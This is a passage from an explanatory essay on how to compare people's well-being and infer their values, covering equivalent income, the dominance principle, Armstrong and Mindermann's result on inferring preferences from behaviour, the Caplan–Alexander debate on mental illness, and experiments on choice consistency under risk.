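The case is about claims, however, and the man may be right that the monument would be better for him. Scanlon separated the two questions more sharply in a later lecture. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, argued that the measures people use in moral argument are usually not the ones they would use to judge their own lives. His examples include the "primary goods" by which Rawls measured fair shares, such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect. Two people could have equal amounts of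 all these while one had a much happier and more successful life. Scanlon thought that such measures leave things out because they cover only what social institutions have a responsibility to provide. (Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities is another attempt to say what governments owe everyone.)

So a committee member could turn down the application for stone without criticising the man's values. If he is as hungry as his neighbour, she might even give both of them the same amount of cash because they are hungry, and let him spend his on stone.

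Someone who rejects objective standards can explain the committee's reaction in other ways. The man chose his project but not his need for food. If a willingness to suffer strengthened people's claims, applicants would have a reason to exaggerate, and fanatics would have the strongest claims. The committee can also confirm that a man is thin more easily than it can confirm what he would give up for his god. These are good reasons for a public fund to pay for rice first, and none of them implies that food is objectively more important than worship. But they don't fully explain the reaction, because many people would still feed the neighbour first even if the committee could read the man's mind and knew that he had been raised from birth to build the monument.

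Scanlon himself found the reasons for using an objective standard "inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning would be circular if it said that hunger is more urgent than an unbuilt monument because people have a stronger claim to food, since the urgency of hunger was supposed to explain why that claim is stronger. A defender of the standard could avoid the circle by replying that people who disagree about religion can all recognise hunger as a misfortune, so they can accept it as a reason for spending common money. But everyone may recognise hunger as a misfortune because nearly everyone wants to eat. The standard would then consist of values that most people share, applied to the few who don't share them.

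### More of everything

A cautious observer might try to avoid these disputes by comparing people only in the easy cases. If Ann has more money than Bob and is also healthier, surely she is better off, however either of them weighs money against health. Economists call this the *dominance principle*: whoever has more of everything that matters is better off. The observer also wants to follow an internal standard, so he adds that a person is better off in whichever of two situations she ranks higher. Each principle seems modest, but the two are inconsistent.

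To see why, write each situation as a pair of numbers, with income first and health second, so that (7, 3) means an income of 7 and health of 3. Ann cares a great deal about health. She ranks situations by the score income + 4 × health. Bob cares more about income, and his score is 4 × income + health. The scores only describe how each of them ranks situations, so it would make no sense to compare Ann's score with Bob's. The observer's two principles commit him to these four judgements:

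| Better off | Worse off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at (2, 8) | Ann at (7, 3) | Ann prefers it: 34 against 19 |
| Ann at (7, 3) | Bob at (6, 2) | Ann has more of both |
| Bob at (6, 2) | Bob at (3, 9) | Bob prefers it: 26 against 21 |
| Bob at (3, 9) | Ann at (2, 8) | Bob has more of both |

These comparisons form a cycle. Ann at (2, 8) is better off than Ann at (7, 3), who is better off than Bob at (6, 2), who is better off than Bob at (3, 9), who is better off than Ann at (2, 8). No measure of well-being can satisfy both principles, because the number it gives Ann at (2, 8) would have to be larger than itself.

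Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt (2011), in *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?*, explain why this conflict arises whenever two people weigh things differently, whatever numbers are chosen. One line can be drawn through all the situations that Ann ranks as equal to her own, and another through all those that Bob ranks as equal to his. If the lines cross, Ann's is higher on one side of the crossing and Bob's on the other. Each can move along their own line without becoming better or worse off by their own ranking, yet Ann may start with more of everything than Bob and, after both have moved, have less of everything.

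Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, prove more generally that the circle can arise even if an observer consults people's values only when neither person has more of everything. Their proof assumes that if one situation is clearly better than another, it will still be better after a small enough loss. An observer could avoid the circle by rejecting this assumption, but then losing a single rupee could reverse a large difference in well-being.

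The same problem can arise for one person buying a car. Pattanaik and Xu use an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which a buyer judges cars by comfort and style. He prefers one car to another if it is better in both respects. Otherwise, he gives more weight to comfort when comparing two Mercedes, and more to style when comparing two Bentleys. He can then prefer a comfortable Mercedes to a stylish one, the stylish Mercedes to a slightly worse Bentley, and that Bentley to a second Bentley that is more comfortable but less stylish. But the second Bentley is better in both respects than the comfortable Mercedes, so he also prefers it to that Mercedes, and his preferences form a cycle.

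Ann and Bob could also be one person whose values change. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, career and circle of friends, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them all. You would then get more of what you want than you would in your old life. Heathwood thinks you would be better off taking the offer, although he would refuse it himself. Someone who judges both lives by your present values will say you would be worse off. An observer who wants to respect your own ranking must choose between your present ranking and the one you would have after taking the drug.

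### Choosing which principle to give up

The dominance principle is hard to abandon. Bob, at (6, 2), and Ann, at (7, 3), both prefer her situation to his, so it sounds odd to insist that she is worse off. But an observer who keeps the principle has to tell at least one of them that they are better off in a situation they like less. He could tell Ann, for example, that she should prefer (7, 3) to (2, 8) because income deserves more weight than she gives it.

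The observer can also make a mistake by leaving out something important. If he records only income and health, the woman whose bank blocks her temple payments appears better off than before, because she has more of both. Adding worship to his records would correct that mistake but would not remove the conflict, since another woman with the same income, health and access to a temple might weigh the three differently.

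Governments face this conflict when they redistribute goods. One egalitarian principle is that moving something from a person who has more of everything to a person who has less of everything is an improvement, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their positions. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, show that once people's preferences differ even slightly, this principle conflicts with the Pareto principle that a change is an improvement if everyone affected prefers it.

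An example with money and hours of home nursing shows how this can happen. Ann and Bob score packages as before, with nursing in place of health. Ann starts with (14, 6) and Bob with (12, 4). Ann has more of both, so the government moves an hour of nursing from her to Bob, leaving them with (14, 5) and (12, 5). It then replaces each package with one that its owner ranks as exactly equal, (6, 7) for Ann and (10, 13) for Bob. Bob now has more of both, so the government moves a unit of money from him to Ann, leaving her with (7, 7) and him with (9, 13). Ann's score has fallen from 38 to 35 and Bob's from 52 to 49, because each transfer took something the giver valued highly and gave it to someone who valued it much less. The government believed that both transfers reduced inequality, but it left both people worse off by their own rankings.

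Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt kept dominance. That meant using the same weights for everyone, which they accept is paternalistic, so they looked for the weights that would override people's opinions least. They used a 2010 survey in which 1,552 people in Flanders rated the importance of nine parts of life on a ten-point scale. The median rating was 9 for health and 6 for education. The researchers then simulated a vote in which respondents gave a set of weights more support the more often it ranked pairs of items as they did.

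Equal weights, a very common choice, received the least support. This may be partly because of how the vote worked, since equal weights can't match the views of a respondent who puts health above education. Still, the result counts against treating equal weights as neutral. The winning weights would be closer to what most people in Flanders think, but someone who disagreed with the majority would find them as external as weights chosen by an expert.

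### Equivalent income

The other choice is to respect each person's ranking and give up dominance. Decancq (2017), in *Measuring Multidimensional Well-being*, sorts measures of well-being into three families: reports of happiness or satisfaction, equivalent incomes, and composite indices that add up things such as income and health. Composite indices that use the same weights for everyone satisfy dominance but ignore differences in what people care about.

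People's happiness reports may not match how they rank their own situations, because their standards can change with their circumstances. Someone who recovers from a long illness might give her life seven out of ten both before and after, even though she strongly prefers her life after recovery. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012), in *Behavioral Fair Social Choice*, conclude that ranking people's situations by happiness does not respect their preferences. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq, in *What good is happiness?*, recommend using satisfaction surveys for a different purpose, to work out how people rank the various parts of life.

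A person's *equivalent income* is the income that, together with a fixed reference level of health, would be exactly as good by her own ranking as her actual situation. In *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2008) describes calculating it by starting with her ordinary income and adding or subtracting what she would be willing to pay for the things that differ from the reference.

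Carol and Dan each have an income of 30 (in thousands of euros a year, say) and health of 8 on a ten-point scale. Carol would give up 6 of income for one more point of health, and Dan would give up only 1. Let's assume that these rates stay the same at every level. Then

equivalent income = income + value of a health point × (health − reference health).

If the reference is full health (10), Carol is two points short. She would give up 12 to gain them, so her equivalent income is 30 − 12 = 18. She thinks living on 18 in full health would be just as good as her present life. Dan would give up only 2 to reach full health, so his equivalent income is 28, and Carol counts as worse off.

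If the reference is 6 instead, Carol and Dan are both two points above it. To make up for falling to that level, Carol would need an extra 12 and Dan an extra 2, so their equivalent incomes are 42 and 32. Carol now counts as better off, although neither life has changed. With a reference of 8, both have an equivalent income of 30.

The reference makes no difference to comparisons within one life. If Carol prefers one situation to another, it will have the higher equivalent income for her whichever reference the evaluator picks. Her own values determine that ranking, but whether she is better or worse off than Dan also depends on the reference level the evaluator picks.

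He also has to accept violations of dominance. If Carol's income rises to 33 and her health to 9, her equivalent income with full health as the reference is 27. Dan, still at income 30 and health 8, has an equivalent income of 28. Carol is richer and healthier than Dan but still counts as worse off, because the one point of health she lacks bothers her so much.

These choices affect which people a government would regard as most in need. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015), in *Happiness, equivalent incomes and respect for individual preferences*, used Russian survey data from 1995 to 2003 to compare equivalent incomes with household spending and reported well-being. Different groups were worst off under the three measures.

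### Why choose full health?

An evaluator can defend a choice of reference level by considering people who are already at it. Fleurbaey notes in the slides *Well being measurement and fairness* that preferences are irrelevant at the reference. If Carol and Dan both had health of 10 and the reference were 10, their equivalent incomes would equal their actual incomes, however differently they felt about health. So the evaluator should choose a level of health at which it seems right to compare people by income alone.

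Full health is a good candidate. When Carol and Dan are both perfectly well, Carol's greater concern for health doesn't put her at a disadvantage, because she couldn't be any healthier. If they also earn the same amount, it is hard to see why either should count as worse off.

This changes when they are ill. Suppose each is two points short of full health because of a bad back. Carol would give up 12 to be rid of it and Dan would give up 2, so the bad back seems the greater misfortune for her. She comes out worse off than Dan if the reference is full health, but better off if it is 6, because she would mind becoming even sicker more than he would. A government that used the lower reference to decide whom to help would put Dan first, even though his back hardly bothers him.

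Someone might reply that Carol is luckier because she treasures her eight points of health, while Dan barely notices his. This reply has some merit, but it would be more persuasive if people regarded illness as normal and every point of health as a gain. Most people instead think of illness as a loss, and someone who shares that view has a reason to measure from full health.

The evaluator subtracts only what a person would herself give up for full health, so a deaf woman who would pay nothing to hear loses nothing from her equivalent income. This also addresses the concern that using full health as the reference could seem insulting to disabled people, by appearing to treat their lives as deficient. The more serious limitation is that the defence depends on health having a natural maximum. Friendship and education have no obvious full amount, so an evaluator who includes them will need some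 other way to choose their reference levels.

The evaluator must also decide what to include. Scanlon's man might have an income of 30 and be willing to live on 5 if the monument were built. If the evaluator includes monuments and takes a finished one as the reference, the man's equivalent income is 5, and he counts as poorer than a neighbour who actually lives on 10. An evaluator who finds this absurd can leave monuments out. But the man ranked the monument above the money, so the decision to include health and exclude the monument has to come from a standard other than his own ranking.

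Even the figures for health depend on Carol knowing what she would give up. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert doubt that people can always rank situations far from their own. Someone who has been ill since childhood may have little idea how she would trade money against health if she were nearly well. They therefore allow a person's ranking to have gaps, which gives a range of equivalent incomes instead of a single figure. If all we know is that a point of health is worth between 3 and 6 to Carol, her equivalent income at full health is between 18 and 24. The whole range is below Dan's 28, so we can still say she is worse off. If a point might be worth as little as 0.5, the range runs from 18 to 29, and we can't tell which of them is worse off until we know more about what Carol values.

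## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person values

If Carol spends her savings on physiotherapy instead of a holiday, we can infer that she probably cares more about her back than about the holiday, but only if we assume that she knew what the treatment could do for her and that she tends to spend money on things she cares about. Without any assumptions of this kind, we could watch her for the rest of her life and learn nothing about her values.

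### Making sense of a stranger

The philosopher Donald Davidson studied a similar problem about language in the 1970s. What people say depends both on what they mean by their words and on what they believe, and a listener can't observe either directly. In one of his examples, two friends are watching a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and one of them calls it a handsome yawl. A yawl looks much the same, but its smaller mast is further back. She may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or she may use the word "yawl" for boats that her friend calls ketches.

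Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is that the listener should assume the speaker is right about most things, by the listener's own standards, and work out what her words mean from there. If she has good eyesight and a clear view of the boat, she probably uses the word differently. Davidson applied the principle to values too. In *Mental Events* (1970), he wrote that an interpreter looks for a theory that makes the other person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". He thought interpretation required charity, because an interpreter who concluded that a stranger was wrong about nearly everything would have no reason to think he had understood the stranger at all.

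So the visitor at the temple has to rely on some of his own values to discover the woman's. He can still conclude that she disagrees with him about religion, as long as they agree about enough else. But when he interprets her charitably, he may be tempted to explain her gift by a motive he shares. If he cares about his standing among his neighbours and not at all about God, he may decide that she gave to win her neighbours' respect.

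Richard Grandy, another American philosopher, objected in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) that charity can count people as right when they have plainly made a mistake. Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person drinking a martini is out of sight in the garden and, by coincidence, is a philosopher. Charity favours the reading on which Paul has a true belief about the man in the garden. The much more sensible reading is that he has a false belief about the man in front of him, since the glass would have fooled anyone.

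Grandy proposed the *principle of humanity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs and desires are connected to one another, and to the world, much as the interpreter's own are. The visitor supposes that the woman forms beliefs and acts on desires roughly as he would in her place, but he doesn't have to think her values are good. This assumption is weaker than Davidson's and leaves room for ordinary mistakes. But the visitor is still using himself as the model, and psychologists have found that observers often overestimate how similar other people are to them.

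### Three explanations of a smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can learn little about a person's values from behaviour without assumptions about how those values lead to choices. They were studying machines that learn people's goals by watching them, but the proof also applies to human observers.

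They describe a person using a *reward function*, R, and a *planner*, p. The reward function gives every action in every situation a score for how well it serves the person's goals. The planner turns those goals into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. Together they produce the person's *policy*, π, which is what he or she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π.

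The observer sees a person's behaviour, π, and wants to know what the person values, R. Behaviour alone does not determine R, just as the area of a field does not determine its width.

Suppose a man smokes whenever he has a cigarette, unless somebody offers him £20 not to. At least three combinations of goal and planner fit his behaviour. The numbers in the table are the scores he gives each outcome.

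| What he values | A cigarette | £20 | Neither | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, and money more | 1 | 5 | 0 | He takes the option with the highest score |
| Not smoking, and not having money even more | −1 | −5 | 0 | He takes the option with the lowest score |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | By habit, he takes money if offered it and otherwise smokes |

A man who dislikes smoking but always does the reverse of what he values is implausible, yet he would behave exactly like a man who enjoys smoking, because the two reversals cancel. If a planner p turns a goal R into behaviour π, and −p treats every goal as p would treat its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

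Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any goal can fit any behaviour. An observer could say that the smoker's only goal is to win an Olympic medal and that his planner produces smoking whatever his goal is, and nothing the smoker does could prove this wrong.

The ambiguity matters to a friend who wants to help him. Suppose the worst life open to the man scores 0 by his apparent goals, the best scores 10, and the friend's plan would give him a life that scores 7, which is 3 short of the best. If his goals are really the reverse, his best life is the one that scored 0, and the same plan falls 7 short. For any plan, the two shortfalls add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5, and the friend can't rule out a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

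### Why more observation does not help

Watching the man in more situations would not settle the question for the friend. The policy covers every situation, so the proof applies even to an observer who has seen everything the man would ever do. For example, if the price of cigarettes doubles and he smokes half as many, he may prefer to keep the money, or he may have a habit of buying less when prices rise.

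Seeing the man in more situations would help a great deal if the friend already knew that the man pursued his goals efficiently. He could offer the man £1, then £2, then £5, and find out what a cigarette was worth to him. Economists make this assumption when they use Paul Samuelson's method of "revealed preference". Armstrong and Mindermann think the assumption is often an acceptable approximation, but they point out that people who fail to reach a goal have not shown that they wanted to fail.

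The friend could sensibly ask the man, but the proof also applies to his answer, because saying "I wish I could stop" is itself behaviour. To treat it as evidence of his values, the friend must assume that the man knows what he values and has no reason to mislead anyone.

Watching more people may not help either. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, give an example in which half of a restaurant's customers order chicken and half order steak, whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu. It could be that half of them like chicken best and half like steak best. It could also be that every customer switches, with half ordering chicken when there are no frogs' legs on the menu and steak when there are, and the other half doing the opposite. If 51% ordered chicken from both menus, at least 2% of the customers would have to prefer chicken consistently, but all the others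 could still be switching.

Seeing a person's reasoning would help only an observer who knew how to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence, and one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want the opposite, to lose to Bob in order to seduce him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. A record of how she reached her decision could reveal which goal she had, but only if the observer already knew which part of the record represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

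### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour gives the wrong answer about what that person values. Most people would dismiss the man who does the reverse of what he values as absurd, and they might use this rule to reject his story as needlessly complicated.

One way to measure the complexity of an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any explanation of a smoker's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. "He does all this and values nothing" and "Everything he does is exactly what he wants" are both barely longer than that description. Anyone who has a sensible explanation can also reverse it by adding two minus signs, one to the smoker's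 values and one to the way he acts on them, and it will still predict the same behaviour.

The sensible explanation is probably much longer. The man might want to stop smoking, but his resolve might weaken in the evenings and after a drink. A full explanation would have to include how much it weakens, and separate the cigarettes he regrets from the ones he is glad he smoked. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples instead of a proof. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of someone's shopping would need to include details like that. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating values from errors.

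The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume that the language is a reasonable one, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Inventing a language wouldn't help the smoker's friend much, though, because he would already have to know the right explanation to design it.

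### Adding assumptions about human error

People judge one another's values every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. One example, from Gorman and Armstrong's *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Davidson's charity and Grandy's humanity are also normative assumptions, and either would rule out the interpretation that a man does the reverse of what he values.

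Such assumptions are easy to defend when nearly everyone shares them. Gorman and Armstrong also mention more contentious ones, such as the assumption that moral values matter more than tastes, and the idea of correcting a person's preferences by removing unconscious fears and prejudices. If the visitor at the temple counts the woman's fear of God as something to remove, he may be left with values much like his own and mistake them for hers.

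One common assumption about error is that people choose partly at random, but are more likely to choose an option the better it is by their own values. This allows for slips, but a smoker who wants to stop does not relapse at random. If he lights up every evening, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that he likes his evening cigarette. Some researchers instead estimate a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, but this works only if they have thought of the right biases.

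Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, use the assumption of random error to infer how much people care about themselves and about others. In their game, a chooser picks between two ways of dividing payoffs with another player. Suppose that option A gives the chooser 3 and the other player 5, while option B gives them 4 and 2. In a simple version of the model, a chooser who gives weight 1 to her own payoff and 0.5 to the other player's scores A at 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 and B at 4 + 1 = 5. The model then assumes that

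probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B) / τ)),

where τ measures how random her choices are. If τ is 1, she chooses A 62% of the time, and if it is 0.5, she chooses A 73% of the time. An observer who doesn't know her weights starts with a bell-shaped range of guesses. After each choice, the observer gives more credence to the weights that made that choice likely.

Stanley and colleagues tested this method on 945 pairs of simulated choosers and observers. After 24 rounds, the observers' estimates of the choosers' altruism correlated with the true figures at 0.886. The correlation was higher when the choosers were more consistent. But the simulated choosers followed the same formula that the observers used to interpret them, so the result shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

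The double negative is still possible in this formula, because every probability stays the same if τ and both weights change sign. No number of rounds could distinguish the generous chooser from one who dislikes payoffs for anybody and tends to pick the option she likes less. Stanley and colleagues exclude that chooser by requiring τ to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption about people but not one inferred from the choices.

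In one experiment, 83 people learned to predict the choices of four computer characters, one of which always took the lower payoff for itself. Under the model, that character wanted less, which is correct because the researchers had programmed it that way. A real person who kept taking less might instead have misunderstood the game. When people played against each other, most gave some weight to a stranger's payoff and about nine times as much to their own, by the model's estimate. The researchers could check the model's predictions of these people's choices but not its explanation of them, because nobody knows the people's true weights.

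### Is mental illness an extreme preference?

The economist Bryan Caplan and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander largely agree about how people with mental illnesses behave, but they have argued for years about whether those people prefer to behave that way.

In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) follows economists in explaining behaviour by a person's preferences and constraints. Flu is a constraint, because it reduces what a person can do. Caplan thinks that most mental illnesses are just unusual preferences. In his view, an alcoholic likes alcohol so much that he will risk his job and family for it, and someone with ADHD dislikes work and likes variety.

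Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" to tell preferences from constraints. If a change in incentives would change a person's behaviour, the person could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. Pointing a gun at a paralysed man won't make him walk, but it would probably make an alcoholic put down his glass. Milder incentives also change behaviour, as people buy fewer hard drugs when the price rises, and many heavy users will stop for a moderate payment.

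Caplan has good reason to be suspicious when psychiatrists call other people's preferences sick. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental illness until a vote in 1973. Caplan argues that the vote reflected a change in psychiatrists' moral judgement, or at least in their willingness to express it, rather than a change in the science. If he is right, they had been using an external standard and presenting it as medicine.

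Alexander replied in 2015, in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, by comparing Alice, who is depressed, with Bob, an executive with flu. For a week both miss work, can't concentrate and lie in bed, though they would like to be up and busy. Caplan says that Alice has a preference and Bob has a constraint, but nobody could tell this from their behaviour. Alexander also describes an alcoholic who goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, gets drunk after a terrible day, and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. Caplan had suggested that alcoholics express regret because it helps them avoid social and legal penalties, but that would be an unlikely reason to attempt suicide.

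Caplan answered in 2020 that flu reduces both ability and desire. He can't lift as much weight when he is ill, whereas someone who is "sick of" a job has lost only the desire to do it. He also said that people who aren't ill often wish they had different preferences and feel remorse about acting on the ones they have. People say "I can't come to your party" when they mean that they don't want to, without attempting an elaborate deception, and heavy drinkers who say they can't stop may be doing much the same.

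Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) that nobody with flu cares how much they can lift. He also described once having shingles without a visible rash and being unable to stop scratching. If someone had threatened to shoot him, he would have sat on his hands and suffered quietly, so by Caplan's test shingles had merely given him a preference for scratching.

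Alexander distinguishes goals, which a person endorses, from urges, which the person would rather not have. In one example, a woman's goal of going to her child's wedding has a strength of 100, but a migraine gives her an urge to stay in a dark room with a strength of 200. She misses the wedding and is miserable about it. If someone threatened to kill her unless she went, her fear of death would add 9,999 in favour of going, and she would go. Her response to the threat would show that a large enough incentive could get her to the wedding, but not that she values a dark room more than her child's wedding.

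In a later post, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander complains that Caplan has never answered the migraine case. He adds the example of a runner who gets tired and stops after 5 kilometres. A demon threatens to kill the runner unless he keeps going, and under repeated threats he manages 7.1 kilometres before he collapses. By Caplan's test, stopping at 5 kilometres was a preference and stopping at 7.1 was a constraint, though the same exhaustion stopped him both times.

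### Limits on self-control

Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, explains more exactly why the gun is misleading. Caplan assumes that people always do what they most want to do at the time. Sripada argues that people have goals, but also spontaneous urges, thoughts and distractions, which they act on unless they stop themselves. In one simple task psychologists use to study this, people press a button for every letter they see except X. Because X is rare, they get into the habit of pressing and have to hold back when it appears. Someone who presses the button for X by mistake hasn't revealed a preference for pressing it.

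A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder can resist any single urge to wash her hands, but she may have hundreds of these urges a day for months. Resisting them is unpleasant and uses up mental capacity that she needs for planning and solving problems. If a student with ADHD resists 99 out of every 100 distractions and faces 200 in a day, she will still give in about twice, which may be enough to spoil her work. Threatening either of them with a gun would test her self-control for a few minutes, but her problem is that she can't keep it up for months.

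The evidence about incentives doesn't settle the dispute, because people who value different things can respond to a payment in the same way. A drug user who stops when he is paid may have preferred the drug to everything except the money, or he may have wanted to stop all along and the payment gave him the help he needed.

What people do about their condition is better evidence. Sripada asks why someone who prefers distraction would go to a clinic month after month for treatment that makes her less distractible. Caplan could say that she wants to avoid other people's disapproval. But if she cares about that more than she enjoys distraction, on his theory she should simply stop being distracted. Elsewhere Caplan has suggested that a depressed person may prefer to lie in bed but have a "meta-preference" not to. Sripada replies that if she most wants to lie in bed, it is hard to see why she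 keeps going to the clinic, and if she most wants to be rid of the desire, something must be stopping her.

In his blog post *How Szasz Helps*, Caplan published a letter from a reader who had recovered from severe anxiety and obsessive habits after learning to think of them as preferences. One commenter was pleased for the reader, but pointed out that somebody who used this idea to escape from a condition does not seem to have preferred it.

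Sripada also has to assume that what people work towards for months is better evidence of what they want than what they do in a weak moment. This is much more plausible than Caplan's assumption, at least as a guide to what people value. Even if an alcoholic prefers the drink while he is drinking it, that doesn't show that he cares about drinking on reflection and over time.

The argument is weaker when someone isn't trying to change. Caplan mentions drug addicts who only want to be left alone, and Sripada accepts that people with paranoid schizophrenia don't usually ask for help with their delusions. A psychiatrist who wants to treat them can't point to a goal they are already pursuing, so has to argue from what they valued before, what they would value if they were well, or an external standard.

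People can also reject an urge because others have taught them to. Alexander considers a religious man in the 1950s who is attracted to men but wants to be straight, marry a woman and raise a family. His attraction is an urge he doesn't endorse, much like the itch. Alexander admits this is awkward, and concludes that calling any condition a disease is partly a value judgement. A doctor who declined to treat the man's attraction as a symptom would refuse him something he sincerely wanted. She would have to rely on her own view of what is good for him, or on a guess that he would stop wanting to change if his church stopped condemning him.

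## Experiments that confront people with their own inconsistent choices

If an observer can't work out a person's values from her behaviour, he can show her two parts of it that conflict and ask which she wants to keep. The woman at the temple might say that the school fees come first. If the visitor then points out that her gifts will leave nothing for the fees, she can give less, take back what she said, or do neither. If she gives less, he has some reason to think the gifts were a mistake by her own standard.

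Economists and psychologists have run experiments like this using gambles for small sums of money. In the most developed version, people first say which rules they want their choices to follow and then make a series of choices. When a person's choices break a rule she endorsed, the researchers show her each conflict and let her change the choices or drop the rule. The researchers still have to assume that she revises because of what she wants and not, for example, to please them.

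### Two rules that people break

*Transitivity* is the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. A person who breaks it has preferences that form a cycle, like the car buyer's. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give an example in which someone could have a reason to break it. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and three gambles pay as follows:

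| Gamble | 1 to 40 | 41 to 70 | 71 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose Tom hates finding out that he would have won more with the gamble he turned down. Between A and B he picks B, because with A he might get €5 and see that B would have paid €14. Between B and C he picks C, because with B he might get €3 when C would have paid €9. But between A and C he picks A, because with C he might get €9 when A would have paid €24. When other researchers offered 100 people the same gambles, with the payoffs halved and in pounds, 21 of them made the same cycle of choices.

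Whichever gamble Tom ends up with, he would rather have a different one, which sounds like a mistake. He could reply that he cares about what he misses as well as what he wins, and that what he misses depends on which two gambles he is choosing between.

*Independence* is the rule that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after each has been mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, use pairs of choices such as the following. The first is between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, and the second is between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. Some people break this rule by taking the certain $23 in the first choice and the 16% chance of $30 in the second.

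The second choice adds the same 80% chance of winning nothing to both options in the first. It is like drawing from a bag of 100 tickets, 80 of them blank. A blank wins nothing, and any other ticket gives you the option you picked from the first pair. An 80% chance of $30 therefore becomes a 20% × 80% = 16% chance of $30. The blank tickets pay the same whichever option you picked, so according to the independence rule they should not affect your choice.

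In the standard theory of choice under risk, a person gives each prize a value, u, and picks the gamble with the highest average value. If winning nothing has a value of zero, then taking the certain $23 implies that

u($23) > 0.8 × u($30),

and taking the 16% chance of $30 implies that 0.16 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($23). Dividing both sides by 0.2 gives

0.8 × u($30) > u($23),

which contradicts the first line. No values for the two prizes fit both choices.

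The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices of this kind in the early 1950s. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was arguing about how a rational person would choose, not describing how real people do. Allais thought a rational person could break the rule. The American statistician Leonard Savage had a theory that required people to follow it, but he broke it himself when he first considered Allais's gambles. After thinking it over, he reversed one of his preferences and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

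### Arguing with people who break a rule

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would side with Savage or Allais. They asked people to make choices like Allais's, showed them written arguments about those choices, and let them choose again. Few people changed their minds, and most of those who had broken the independence rule broke it again.

Herweg and colleagues point out that only 29 people took part and the choices were hypothetical. But Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 and 2025 with larger groups and up-to-date methods, and they also found that people often stuck to choices that broke the rule after reading an argument against those choices.

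People who stick to their choice may have understood the argument and rejected it, or may not have followed it, while those who give in may agree with the argument or assume that a professor knows best. In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the argument without first asking people whether they wanted to follow the rule in general.

### Asking people to pick the rules first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) recruited 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, and showed them diagrams of six rules. Coloured circles in the diagrams stood for gambles that could pay from $0 to $30.

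Endorsing a rule affected what a participant later received. For example, if she endorsed transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, she could automatically receive A instead of C. If she didn't endorse it, she would choose between A and C herself. Participants had to think about each rule for at least 30 seconds before deciding whether to endorse it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule to check whether people would endorse anything an experimenter showed them. The opposite of transitivity, for example, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants endorsed the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

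Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which the researchers had picked because people in earlier studies had broken the rules on them. Endorsing a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

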